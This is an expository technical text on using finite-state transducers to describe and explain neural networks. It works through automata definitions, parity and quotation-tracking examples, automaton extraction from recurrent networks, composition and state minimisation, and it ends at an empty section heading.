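# Finite-State Transducers as Descriptions and Explanations of Neural Networks

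## Sequences, automata and neural networks

A finite-state transducer is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and gives an output at each step. Linguists build transducers for tasks like turning "cat" into "cats". Researchers who study neural networks use them to describe what a trained network does, because nobody can see this from the very long list of numbers that makes up the network. A transducer that behaved the same way on sequences would let them study a table of states and transitions instead. Whether such a table exists for a given network, and how much it would explain, depends on what finite machines can do and how networks process sequences.

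### Strings and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as letters, digits, or the word fragments that language models read. A string is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of symbols from the alphabet. For example, 1101 is a string over the alphabet {0, 1}. A formal language is a set of strings, usually an infinite one, such as the set of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s.

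A finite automaton, or acceptor, decides whether a string belongs to a language. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting states. Its transition function gives exactly one next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. The automaton reads the string from left to right and accepts it if the last symbol leaves the automaton in an accepting state. For the language of even numbers of 1s, two states are enough:

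| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start, accepting) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

This parity checker moves to Odd, Even, Even and Odd as it reads 1101, so it rejects the string. Its state holds only one bit of information about the symbols it has read. The strings 11 and 0000 both leave it in Even, so any further input has the same result after either string.

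A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its strings. Many simple languages are not regular, such as the language of balanced brackets. To recognize it, an automaton would need a separate state for each number of open brackets, and that number has no limit.

An acceptor accepts or rejects a sequence after reading all of it. The parity checker becomes a transducer if it instead prints its state after every symbol, which turns 1101 into the sequence odd, even, even, odd. The formal definition adds an output alphabet and an output function to the automaton's other parts, as in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025).

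### Recurrent networks

Neural networks compute with numbers, so each symbol first has to become a vector, a list of numbers. The simplest scheme has one place per symbol, with a 1 in the place of the current symbol and 0 everywhere else. A recurrent network then keeps an activation vector $h$ and updates it each time a symbol arrives:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the symbol at step $t$, and $f$ is the same function at every step. Training adjusts the weights inside $f$. In the simple recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1988, the update is $h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t)$, where $W_h$ and $W_x$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ maps each number into a fixed range. Another function, the read-out, turns $h_t$ into an output, such as the probability that the string belongs to the language.

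A recurrent network resembles an automaton. *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) matches activation vectors with states, the initial vector with the start state, and the read-out with the division into accepting and rejecting states. *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Giles, Miller and colleagues, likewise compares the network's update to the automaton's transition function, which plays the same role but has no weights. But an automaton has finitely many states, while the numbers in $h$ vary continuously.

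The parity checker is small enough to build by hand as a recurrent network. Take two units, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0. At each step, compute $u_{t-1} - v_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is simply the digit 0 or 1. Unit $u$ becomes 1 if this sum is at least 1, unit $v$ becomes 1 if it is at least 2, and otherwise each becomes 0. The read-out is $u_t - v_t$, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. On 1101 the network does this:

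| Symbol read | Activation vector (u, v) | Read-out | State of the parity checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0, 0) | 0 | Even |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | Odd |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | Even |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | Even |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | Odd |

This network is correct on every string, but it uses three activation vectors where the automaton has two states. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) correspond to Even, and the difference between them records whether the last symbol was a 1, which doesn't help with the task.

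A network of $n$ units whose values are only 0 or 1 has at most $2^n$ activation vectors, so it is a finite-state system, as Siegelmann (1996) notes. Most trained networks use smooth functions instead, and their activation vectors rarely repeat exactly. To treat such a network as a finite-state system, one has to choose a discretisation, a rule for deciding which vectors count as the same.

### Transformers

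The transformer, the design behind most current language models, does not pass one activation vector along the string. It computes a vector at every position, in a stack of layers, and each layer looks back over the earlier positions through an operation called attention. In the versions that predict the next symbol, attention at position $t$ computes a score for every position $i$ up to and including $t$, converts the scores into weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average

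$$a_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is a vector that the layer derives from position $i$. The scores depend on what is at the two positions, so the weights differ from string to string. The layer then processes each position separately and hands its results to the layer above.

A transformer at position 1,000 can therefore read position 3 directly, whereas a recurrent network has to carry the information through 997 updates in a vector of fixed length. The transformer's store of vectors grows with the string. On the parity task, an attention step with equal weights gives the proportion of 1s so far, and other parts of the network then have to compute from this whether the count is odd. This procedure has no state that switches between Even and Odd from one symbol to the next, although its outputs may be identical to the parity checker's.

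### Components, and what interpretability research asks of them

Interpretability research studies how trained networks work. It often focuses on one component, which can be any part of the network that a researcher chooses to study. A neuron is a single unit that produces one number at each position. A layer is a block of parallel units that together produce an activation vector. A learned feature is typically a direction in the space of a layer's activation vectors, or a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers look for features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

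Researchers ask which inputs activate a component, which other parts of the network it depends on, and how forcing it on or off changes the output. When the network processes a sequence, a neuron or feature produces one number per position. Rounding these numbers gives a string, so the component maps strings to strings.

Unit $v$ in the parity network turns 1101 into 0100. It becomes active on a 1 if the number of earlier 1s is odd, so describing it as a detector of 1s would be wrong: the string has three 1s, and $v$ is active on only the second. The two states of the parity checker supply exactly the memory this rule needs. This small example shows why a transducer might describe a component better than a list of the symbols that activate it.

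### From nerve nets to transformers

Finite automata and neural networks have a common origin. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described idealised neurons that have fixed thresholds and connections and either fire or stay silent. The outside input and the activity of every neuron at one moment together determine what McCulloch and Pitts called the state, and the wiring determines the next state. The online text *McCulloch and Pitts' neural logical calculus* describes the 1943 paper as the accepted starting point of both fields.

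Stephen Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked which kinds of events such a net can respond to by firing a certain neuron, and which a finite automaton can respond to by entering one of certain states. His answer was the "regular events", the origin of the term "regular". George Mealy and Edward Moore introduced automata with outputs in the 1950s, as Yu (1997) records in *Regular Languages*. In 1967 Marvin Minsky proved that any finite-state machine can be simulated by a neural net. According to *Minsky's neural automata*, he worked with Mealy machines, which are transducers whose output depends on the current state and the symbol being read.

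These results all concerned nets that someone designs, and left open what a network does when it learns from examples. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. The grammar used each of its five letters in two places, with different continuations, so the current letter alone did not determine what could follow. After training the network on 60,000 strings, they tested it on 70,000 random ones, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others.

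When the network's activation vectors were then recorded and sorted by similarity, they fell into groups that matched the nodes of the grammar, which are the states of the corresponding automaton, regardless of which letter the network had just read. Inside each group, however, the vectors formed smaller groups according to the path that had led to the node, much as (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in the parity network. And when the network had more hidden units than the task required, it could pass the same tests without any clear grouping by node.

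Giles and colleagues turned this observation into a procedure for extracting an automaton from a network. They divided the space of activation vectors into regions, treated each region as a state, recorded the transition each symbol caused from each state, and removed redundant states. In one experiment, a program generated a random ten-state automaton without showing it to them. They trained networks on 1,000 labelled strings and extracted a machine identical to the hidden automaton. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also extracted an automaton from a trained network.

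Nearly all of this early work concerned acceptors, and the networks learned to answer yes or no. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) trains recurrent networks to produce an output for each input symbol, and extracts transducers for real linguistic data such as word inflection. However, it aims to produce an accurate transducer, and alters the training so that the network behaves more like a finite machine. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about networks trained without this change.

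*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) presents a method for extracting Moore machines from transformers that have learned regular languages. Moore machines are transducers whose output depends only on the current state.

### Three claims about a machine and a network

The claim that a machine extracted from a network describes that network could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

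The weakest is behavioural agreement, which means that the machine and the network give the same outputs on the same inputs. Even this is easy to misjudge. Giles and colleagues tested their networks on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols and found errors, usually on fewer than 1% of them. The extracted automaton made none, and they reported that it outperformed the network. It is therefore a better guide to the grammar, but it misdescribes the network on exactly the strings where the network errs. Agreement on a sample can also mislead. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* reports that a common accuracy measure can show a perfect score when the transformer has learned the wrong language.

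A network implements a machine if its activations play the causal roles of the machine's states and transitions. One can check this in the parity network by overwriting its activation vector partway through a string. If the vector is (0, 0), replacing it with (1, 1) leaves every later output the same, because both vectors stand for Even. Replacing it with (1, 0) flips every later output, just as if someone had moved the automaton to Odd. A transformer that computes the parity from scratch at each position may produce the same outputs as the parity checker, but overwriting its answer at position 5 changes nothing at position 6, so it doesn't implement the checker's transitions.

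McCulloch and Pitts showed that a net that learns can be replaced by an equivalent net whose connections never change, but said that neither of them considered this formal equivalence "a factual explanation". They also warned that the inference from observed behaviour to a particular net "is not unique".

The third claim, that the machine helps a person understand the network, does not follow from the other two. Any finite record of inputs and outputs can be turned into a tree-shaped transducer with a separate state for every prefix of a string in the record. As Ginn and colleagues point out, such a tree reproduces the data perfectly but does not generalise to other strings. For the 65,535 test strings it would have 65,535 states, and reading it would be no easier than reading the record. A small machine that is slightly wrong may be more useful. Someone who knows the two-row parity table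 can predict nearly everything that a network with a 1% error rate does on that task, and can look for the strings where the prediction fails.

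## The definition of a finite-state transducer

The parity checker needs only a two-row table because it has only two states. The general definition keeps the same ingredients and gives each a symbol. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* defines a finite-state transducer as six parts:

$$M = (Q, A, B, \delta, \gamma, q_0)$$

$Q$ is a finite set of states and $q_0$ is the start state. $A$ and $B$ are the input and output alphabets. As in an automaton, the transition function $\delta: Q \times A \to Q$ gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The output function $\gamma: Q \times A \to B$ gives the output. For the parity checker, $Q$ is {Even, Odd}, $q_0$ is Even, $A$ is {0, 1}, $B$ is {even, odd}, and $\gamma(q, a)$ is the name of the state $\delta(q, a)$.

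Both functions take one symbol at a time. To run the machine on a string, one applies $\delta$ repeatedly. Write $\varepsilon$ for the empty string, $w$ for any string and $a$ for a single symbol:

$$\hat\delta(q, \varepsilon) = q, \qquad \hat\delta(q, wa) = \delta(\hat\delta(q, w), a)$$

The output at step $t$ is then

$$b_t = \gamma(\hat\delta(q_0, a_1 \dots a_{t-1}),\, a_t)$$

So the machine turns a string of $n$ symbols into a string of $n$ outputs, and output $t$ depends only on the first $t$ inputs. A neuron in a network that reads from left to right meets the same two constraints, because it has one value per position and that value can't depend on later symbols.

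### A neuron that responds inside quotation marks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. They mainly used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which keep a separate vector of memory cells and use gates to control when to overwrite them. Some cells turned on inside quotation marks. One kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100.

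An invented example is a cell of this kind in a network that reads program code. In many programming languages, a double quotation mark opens a piece of text and the next one closes it. A backslash inside the text stops the next character from closing it, so `\"` is part of the text. We treat each character as one of three input symbols: quote, backslash, or letter, which covers everything else. The cell's value lies between −1 and 1. We count the cell as active (output 1) if the value is at least 0.5, and as inactive (output 0) otherwise.

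Suppose that, with this threshold, the cell is active on everything between the marks and inactive on the marks themselves. Three states are enough to describe it. Each entry below gives the next state and the output:

| Current state | Letter | Quote | Backslash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside (start) | Outside, 0 | Inside, 0 | Outside, 0 |
| Inside | Inside, 1 | Outside, 0 | Escaped, 1 |
| Escaped | Inside, 1 | Inside, 1 | Inside, 1 |

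This is a Mealy machine, because the output depends on both the state and the symbol. No two of its states are interchangeable. A letter produces 0 from Outside but 1 from the other two, and a quote produces 0 from Inside but 1 from Escaped. On the string `a"b\"c"a` the cell and the machine run as follows, with made-up cell values:

| Symbol read | Cell value | Output | State entered |
|---|---|---|---|
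| `a` | −0.9 | 0 | Outside |
| `"` | 0.2 | 0 | Inside |
| `b` | 0.8 | 1 | Inside |
| `\` | 0.9 | 1 | Escaped |
| `"` | 0.7 | 1 | Inside |
| `c` | 0.9 | 1 | Inside |
| `"` | −0.6 | 0 | Outside |
| `a` | −0.9 | 0 | Outside |

The cell is active on only the second of the three quotation marks, so a list of active symbols is not enough to describe it. The same is true of unit $v$ in the parity network.

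### The same neuron as a Moore machine

In a Moore machine the output function takes only the state, so each state has one fixed output. After reading each symbol, the machine emits the output of the state it has just entered. The start state's output before the first symbol is ignored.

Two of the three states above already meet this requirement, since every transition into Outside has output 0 and the only transition into Escaped has output 1. The trouble is Inside. The opening mark leads there with output 0, while every other route into it has output 1. Splitting Inside in two solves the problem, at the price of a fourth state:

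| State | Output | Next on letter | Next on quote | Next on backslash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside (start) | 0 | Outside | Opened | Outside |
| Opened | 0 | Inside | Outside | Escaped |
| Inside | 1 | Inside | Outside | Escaped |
| Escaped | 1 | Inside | Inside | Inside |

Opened and Inside have identical transitions and differ only in their output. The same method converts any Mealy machine to a Moore machine by making one copy of each state for each output that can accompany a transition into it. The resulting machine has at most $|Q| \times |B|$ states. Converting a Moore machine to a Mealy machine needs no new states, because one can write each state's output on the transitions into it.

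Some definitions attach a Moore machine's output to the state it is in before it reads the symbol, so the machine can only reproduce the cell's outputs one step late. A count of states therefore means little unless the form of the machine is also given, because a three-state machine of one form can behave the same as a four-state machine of another.

### Choices that come before the table

The table depends on several earlier decisions, including the choice of threshold. If the threshold is 0 instead of 0.5, the opening mark, with its value of 0.2, counts as active. Every transition into Inside then has output 1, and the Moore machine needs only three states, even though the network is the same.

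A researcher could also define "active" by effect rather than by value. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, measured how much the network's predictions changed at each position, and collected the positions that accounted for 90% of the total change. A language model then wrote candidate descriptions of where the weight matters, in the form of short Python functions that take a text and a position and return true or false. One function returns true if the previous token is a double quotation mark and the current one consists of letters. It is equivalent to a two-state transducer that remembers whether the last token was a quotation mark. On the string above, read one character at a time, it would return true at `b`, `c` and the final `a`, so it does not describe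 being inside a quotation.

The choice of input symbols can determine whether a deterministic machine exists. In the programming language C, `'"'` stands for a single character and opens no quotation. The three-symbol alphabet counts the apostrophe as a letter, so `'"'x` and `a"bx` both become letter, quote, letter, letter. The final `x` is outside a quotation in the first case and inside one in the second. A cell that handles both correctly gives different outputs for the same string of symbols, so no table like the ones above can match it. Making the apostrophe a fourth symbol removes the conflict but requires more states. Language models usually read tokens of several characters, so a single token can contain both the last letter of a quotation and the closing mark, but the neuron has only one value for the whole token.

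The domain is the set of strings on which the machine is supposed to match the neuron. Novels contain hardly any backslashes, so a machine without the Escaped state would fit the cell just as well on them. The domain also includes the length of the strings, because a cell that tracks a quotation for 230 characters might lose it after 5,000, and the table would then be correct only on short strings. "This neuron is a three-state machine" is a definite claim only once the symbols, the threshold and the domain are specified.

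### Empty moves, guesses and relations

The machines so far write exactly one symbol for each symbol they read. Linguists often need outputs that are longer or shorter than the input, as when "cat" becomes "cats". Ginn and colleagues therefore allow a transition to read nothing or to write nothing, using $\varepsilon$ in place of the missing symbol. Another way to add the final "s" is to let the machine append a string after the input ends. *From Finite-Valued Nondeterministic Transducers to Deterministic Two-Tape Automata* (2020) gives "subsequential" as the usual name for deterministic machines with this feature, although some researchers call them "sequential".

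A nondeterministic transducer has a transition relation instead of a transition function, so the same state and symbol may allow several next states, each with its own output. It also has final states, and may have several start states. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) uses accepting paths, which begin in a start state and end in a final state, to define what such a machine computes. Each accepting path pairs the string it reads with the string it writes, and the set of these pairs is a relation between strings. The relation is a function if no input string is paired with two different outputs. An acceptor is the special case in which every transition writes the symbol it reads.

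Every nondeterministic acceptor has a deterministic equivalent, but some nondeterministic transducers compute functions that no deterministic transducer can. *Approximate Problems for Finite Transducers* (Filiot, Jecker et al., 2025) gives the example of a function that moves the last symbol of a string to the front, turning abb into bab. A deterministic machine can't write anything until it has read the last symbol, so it would have to store the whole string, which a finite set of states can't do for strings of arbitrary length.

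A nondeterministic machine can write the last symbol before reading it by following a separate path for each possibility. On abb, the path for strings ending in b writes "ba" on reading the first symbol, copies the next b, and writes nothing for the final b. The path for strings ending in a never reaches a final state, so it contributes no input-output pair. Filiot and colleagues note that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a given transducer computes a function, and whether a deterministic machine could compute that function.

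A neuron that reads from left to right can't compute the last-symbol function either, so a description of one doesn't need guesses of this kind. Nondeterminism appears in such descriptions instead when the input symbols or the states are too coarse, as with the apostrophe, so that the same state and symbol can lead to different results. One can keep all the alternatives as a relation, attach probabilities to them to get a weighted machine, or distinguish the symbols or states more finely.

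### A recurrent network as a transducer

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, describe a layer of a recurrent network by three sets and two functions. The sets contain the possible activation vectors $Z$, inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$. The functions are

$$f: Z \times X \to Z, \qquad g: Z \times X \to Y$$

These have the same form as $\delta$ and $\gamma$. If the three sets are finite, the layer is a Mealy machine. In an Elman network with $m$ units, $Z$ is instead $\mathbb{R}^m$, the set of all lists of $m$ real numbers, and $f$ is the network's update. The network meets every part of the definition of a transducer except finiteness.

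A single neuron fits in by a change of output function. For unit $j$ and threshold $\theta$, set

$$\gamma_j(h, x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(h, x)_j \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All the neurons in a layer therefore share one transition function and differ only in $\gamma_j$. Nowak and colleagues note more generally that the same transitions can support different read-outs. This explains how a single cell can need three states although its output takes only two values, because its own number does not have to hold all the memory. In an LSTM with $m$ cells, each element of $Z$ is a pair of vectors containing $2m$ numbers in total, and any of these numbers may affect the quotation cell's next value. The information that the last symbol was a backslash could be stored anywhere among them.

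Strictly speaking, a network on a real computer has finitely many states, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. But the largest one-layer LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained had 512 cells, so its state consisted of 1,024 numbers. At 32 bits each, these can take up to $2^{32{,}768}$ combinations of values, which is too many to list in a table.

Finite arithmetic also makes it less obvious that $f$ is a function. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for rounded numbers, $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, but $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ gives 1. Hardware and compilers may reorder such sums for speed, sometimes differently from one run to the next, so the same activation vector and input can produce different next vectors. Nowak and colleagues therefore require that operations within each update follow a fixed order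 and that each update finish before the next starts.

### Layers in cascade

Most networks have several layers, and each layer reads the outputs of the one below. Transducers have a matching operation, composition. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), which concerns ways of forcing a language model's output to follow a grammar, defines it as feeding the output of one transducer into the input of another. For two Mealy machines, a state of the composed machine is a pair $(p, q)$ with one state from each:

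$$\delta((p, q), a) = \big(\delta_1(p, a),\ \delta_2(q, \gamma_1(p, a))\big)$$

$$\gamma((p, q), a) = \gamma_2(q, \gamma_1(p, a))$$

Suppose a second neuron reads the output of the quotation cell and is active only when that output changes from 0 to 1. It needs two states to record whether its last input was 0 or 1, and it starts in the state for 0. On `a"b\"c"a` the quotation cell outputs 00111100, and the second neuron turns this into 00100000. The composed machine marks the first character of each quotation. It can reach only four of the 3 × 2 = 6 possible pairs of states: Outside with 0, Inside with 0, Inside with 1, and Escaped with 1. These correspond to the four states of the Moore machine, because the second neuron's state and the Moore machine's state both record the quotation cell's last output.

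Nowak and colleagues treat a deep recurrent network as a cascade of this kind. A wiring function between each pair of neighbouring layers computes the upper layer's input from both the input and the output of the layer below. The network's state set consists of all combinations of one activation vector from each layer.

A single symbol affects both machines in such a cascade. In the example, a quote moves the lower machine from Outside to Inside, from Inside to Outside, or from Escaped to Inside. Its effect on the upper machine depends on the lower machine's state before the step. If that state was Outside or Inside, the lower machine outputs 0 and the upper machine moves to "the last input was 0". If it was Escaped, the lower machine outputs 1 and the upper machine moves to its other state. Each symbol thus corresponds to a change of the lower states together with a rule that assigns a change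 of the upper states to each lower state. Algebraists call the system of all such combinations a wreath product.

Nowak and colleagues prove that every change an input symbol can cause in a deep recurrent network belongs to the wreath product built from its layers, as long as the evaluation order is consistent. This lets them study what a stack of layers can compute by studying the individual layers. Krohn and Rhodes had already proved that any finite machine breaks down into simple components, such as two-state memories and counters that return to zero. If a language requires a component that no permitted layer can supply, no stack of those layers, of any depth, recognises the language.

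A component high up in a network reads activation vectors, not text. A transducer that maps text to the component's activity therefore has to include everything the layers below contribute, and composition multiplies the number of possible states with each layer. Ten layers of three states each allow up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, although the network may reach far fewer. Nowak and colleagues treat only recurrent networks and leave transformers to future work, since one would first have to rewrite attention as a recurrence.

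*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a transformer circuit that works differently from a transducer. The transformers it studies have most of their weights set to zero and were trained on Python code, where a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit that predicts the closing mark, an early layer detects quotation marks and records their type. At later positions, an attention layer copies the type from the opening mark. A transducer with one state for each type of open quotation could make the same predictions, but the transformer, as in the parity example, carries no state from symbol to symbol.

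### Questions that an algorithm can settle

Two deterministic transducers are equivalent if they give the same output on every string. An algorithm can decide this even though there are infinitely many strings. It runs both machines from their start states on the same input, lists every pair of states they can reach together, and checks that the outputs agree for each pair and each symbol. There are at most $|Q_1| \times |Q_2|$ pairs, so the search ends. The Mealy and Moore machines for the quotation cell reach only four pairs: Outside with Outside, Inside with Opened, Inside with Inside, and Escaped with Escaped. With three symbols, this makes twelve comparisons, all of which succeed, so the two machines are equivalent.

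An algorithm can also find the minimal machine. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* calls two states "apart" if some string produces different outputs from them, and points to a 1971 algorithm by John Hopcroft that finds such states efficiently. In outline, the algorithm first groups states that give the same output on every symbol. It then splits any group in which a symbol sends two members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. States that are still together can be merged, because no later input would produce different outputs from them. Composition needs no search, since the formulas above construct the composed machine directly, and it is again deterministic.

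Equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic transducers, as Filiot, Jecker and colleagues (2016) recall in *On Equivalence and Uniformisation Problems for Finite Transducers*, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of machines. *Undecidability in Finite Transducers, Defense Systems and Finite Substitutions* (2021) cites Ibarra's proof that this holds even if one of the two alphabets, input or output, has only one symbol. To show how many outputs a single input can have, Filiot and colleagues give an example that relates a string of $n$ copies of a to every string of $2i$ copies, for $i$ from 0 to $n - 1$. The input aaa has three outputs (the empty string, aa and aaaa), and longer inputs have more. Two equivalent machines may also write the same output at very different times, so running them side by side is no longer enough to decide whether they are equivalent. Equivalence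 is decidable if the number of outputs per input has a fixed limit, as it does for every transducer that computes a function.

A researcher who extracts two deterministic tables from the same neuron, perhaps with different thresholds, can therefore determine exactly whether they agree. The same method is impractical for comparing a table with the network itself. With real-valued activations, the search through pairs of a state and an activation vector might never end. With 32-bit numbers it would eventually end, but for the 512-cell LSTM and the three-state table it could have to check as many as $3 \times 2^{32{,}768}$ pairs.

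## What the states and transitions stand for

Outside, Inside and Escaped are convenient names for the quotation cell's three states, but the table would work just as well if they were called 1, 2 and 3. A state gets its meaning from the strings that lead to it and from what can happen afterwards. Whatever follows, the cell responds the same way after `a` as after `"b"`, so the machine does not need separate states for the two strings, and both lead to Outside.

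### Histories with the same future

Call the string read so far a history, and any string that might follow it a continuation. Let $f$ be the function from input strings to output strings that a component computes, with one output per symbol, and let $P(w)$ be the last output in $f(w)$. Two histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if

$$P(uw) = P(vw) \quad \text{for every non-empty continuation } w$$

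The histories `"b` and `"b\` are not equivalent, because the cell outputs 0 for a quote after the first and 1 for a quote after the second. The histories `"` and `"b` are equivalent, although the cell's last output was 0 in the first and 1 in the second, because past outputs don't affect what comes next. If $w$ could also be empty, the definition would separate these two histories, as the Moore machine does with its states Opened and Inside.

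Equivalence sorts all histories into classes. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) states the Mealy version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem: a Mealy machine computes $f$ if and only if there are finitely many classes, and the classes correspond to the states of the minimal machine.

To see why, take the classes as states, with the class of the empty string as the start state. Reading $a$ in the class of $u$ outputs $P(ua)$ and leads to the class of $ua$. This is well defined because every member of the class gives the same result. A continuation of $ua$ is a continuation of $u$ that begins with $a$, so if $u$ and $v$ are equivalent, $ua$ and $va$ are too, a property that *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) calls right congruence.

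Conversely, suppose a machine with $n$ states computes $f$. Two histories that lead to the same state have the same future outputs, so there are at most $n$ classes. The machine built from the classes has exactly one state per class, so no machine for $f$ has fewer states.

Some functions have infinitely many classes. A function that checks whether brackets balance, for example, has a separate class for each number of unclosed brackets, because three closing brackets balance three opening ones but not four or five.

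The same idea works for transducers that can write several symbols at a time, or none. Two histories are equivalent if each can be assigned a fixed string such that, for every continuation, both outputs consist of the assigned string followed by the same remainder. For example, if a transducer forms plurals by copying a word and adding "s", "cat" and "dog" are equivalent. *Myhill-Nerode Relation for Sequentiable Structures* (2017) proves that a function with $n$ such classes has a subsequential transducer with $n$ states, if the transducer can write a fixed string before it starts reading.

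### Why there is only one minimal machine

Any other machine for $f$ with as few states as the one built from the classes differs from it only in the names of its states. We can label each of its states with the class of the histories that lead to it. Every class appears as a label at least once, and there are as many states as classes, so every class appears exactly once. The transitions and outputs must also agree, since $f$ determines both. *Tree Automata* (2015) lists this uniqueness among the basic properties of Mealy machines, and Peyrière (2021), in *Moore machines duality*, gives an elementary proof for Moore machines.

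Once the form of the machine is fixed, the behaviour therefore determines the number of states in the minimal machine. Two researchers who describe the same neuron exactly, with the same symbols and threshold, will get the same table after they remove redundant states. But this holds only if the domain includes all strings. For example, on text without backslashes, several different two-state machines fit the quotation cell equally well.

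### Merging states by partition refinement

A machine can be correct and still have more states than it needs. The one below keeps count of the 1s up to four and then starts again, but outputs only whether the count is even or odd. Each entry gives the next state and the output:

| Current state | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (start) | $q_0$, even | $q_1$, odd |
| $q_1$ | $q_1$, odd | $q_2$, even |
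| $q_2$ | $q_2$, even | $q_3$, odd |
| $q_3$ | $q_3$, odd | $q_0$, even |

The method of grouping and splitting outlined earlier, known as partition refinement, finds the states to merge. *On level-transitivity and exponential growth* (2016) defines it by a sequence of relations:

$$x \equiv_0 y \iff \gamma(x,a) = \gamma(y,a) \text{ for every } a$$

$$x \equiv_{k+1} y \iff x \equiv_k y \text{ and } \delta(x,a) \equiv_k \delta(y,a) \text{ for every } a$$

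The first relation groups states by their immediate outputs. $q_0$ and $q_2$ both output even on 0 and odd on 1, while $q_1$ and $q_3$ do the reverse, so the groups are $\{q_0, q_2\}$ and $\{q_1, q_3\}$. The next round checks where the members of each group go. On 0, every state stays where it is. On 1, $q_0$ and $q_2$ both move into the second group, and $q_1$ and $q_3$ both move into the first. No group splits, so another round would repeat the same test, and the procedure can stop. Treating each group as one state gives the parity checker.

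The result depends on the outputs as well as the transitions. Suppose a machine has the same four states and transitions, but outputs "yes" if the number of 1s so far is a multiple of four and "no" otherwise. Then $q_0$ outputs yes on 0, $q_3$ outputs yes on 1, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ output no on both, so the first grouping is $\{q_0\}$, $\{q_1, q_2\}$, $\{q_3\}$. But on 1, $q_1$ moves to $q_2$ and $q_2$ moves to $q_3$, which are in different groups, so the pair splits and all four states remain. The string 11 produces "no, no" from $q_1$ and "no, yes" from $q_2$.

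The procedure always ends, because each round either splits a group or is the last. For an acceptor with $n$ states, *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives a maximum of $n - 2$ rounds after the first grouping. The example is also relevant to networks, since all the neurons in a recurrent layer share one transition function, but one neuron's minimal machine may have two states and another's four.

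Trained networks seem to produce redundant states routinely. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units on the parity of all binary strings of up to 10 symbols. At intervals during training, they extracted a machine, counting two histories as one state if the network gave them the same activation vector. The machine first grew into a tree with a separate state for every history. Then, as the training error reached zero, vectors began to merge, and the network became accurate on strings far longer than any in training.

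All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged had the same future outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this by the smoothness of the network. If two histories require the same future outputs, and the network already handles one of them correctly, training can reduce the error on the other by moving its vector towards the vector of the first. Merging histories that require different outputs would cause errors. But many pairs with the same future outputs never merged, especially pairs that included a short history, so the final machine had far more than two states. Hopcroft's minimisation algorithm reduced it to the parity checker.

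The same experiment on a transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging in the hidden layer, though the attention weights showed a similar pattern. The lack of clear merging is unsurprising, since a transformer doesn't pass a single vector from symbol to symbol.

### What a transition records

If a state is a class of histories with the same future, a transition describes how one more symbol changes that future. Write $f_u(w)$ for the outputs that the machine gives on $w$ after the history $u$. Then

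$$f_u(aw) = P(ua)\, f_{ua}(w)$$

so reading $a$ produces one output and replaces $f_u$ by $f_{ua}$. When the quotation cell's machine is in Inside, a letter and a backslash both output 1. They differ only in the next state, which determines whether a following quote will close the quotation. The transition relation, the set of triples of state, symbol and next state, contains all such differences, including those that the current output does not show.

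The table doesn't show which neurons hold the parity or what arithmetic updates it. The parity network from the first section adds, subtracts and compares with thresholds. Another network could store a single number, starting at 1, and multiply it by −1 each time the input is 1. Llarena (2024), in *Automata in Space*, gives a version that stores two numbers and swaps them each time the input is 1. All three networks have the same minimal machine, a table with two rows. Llarena therefore treats the path through the states and the operations that carry it out as separate levels of explanation.

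### When groups of activation vectors form a machine

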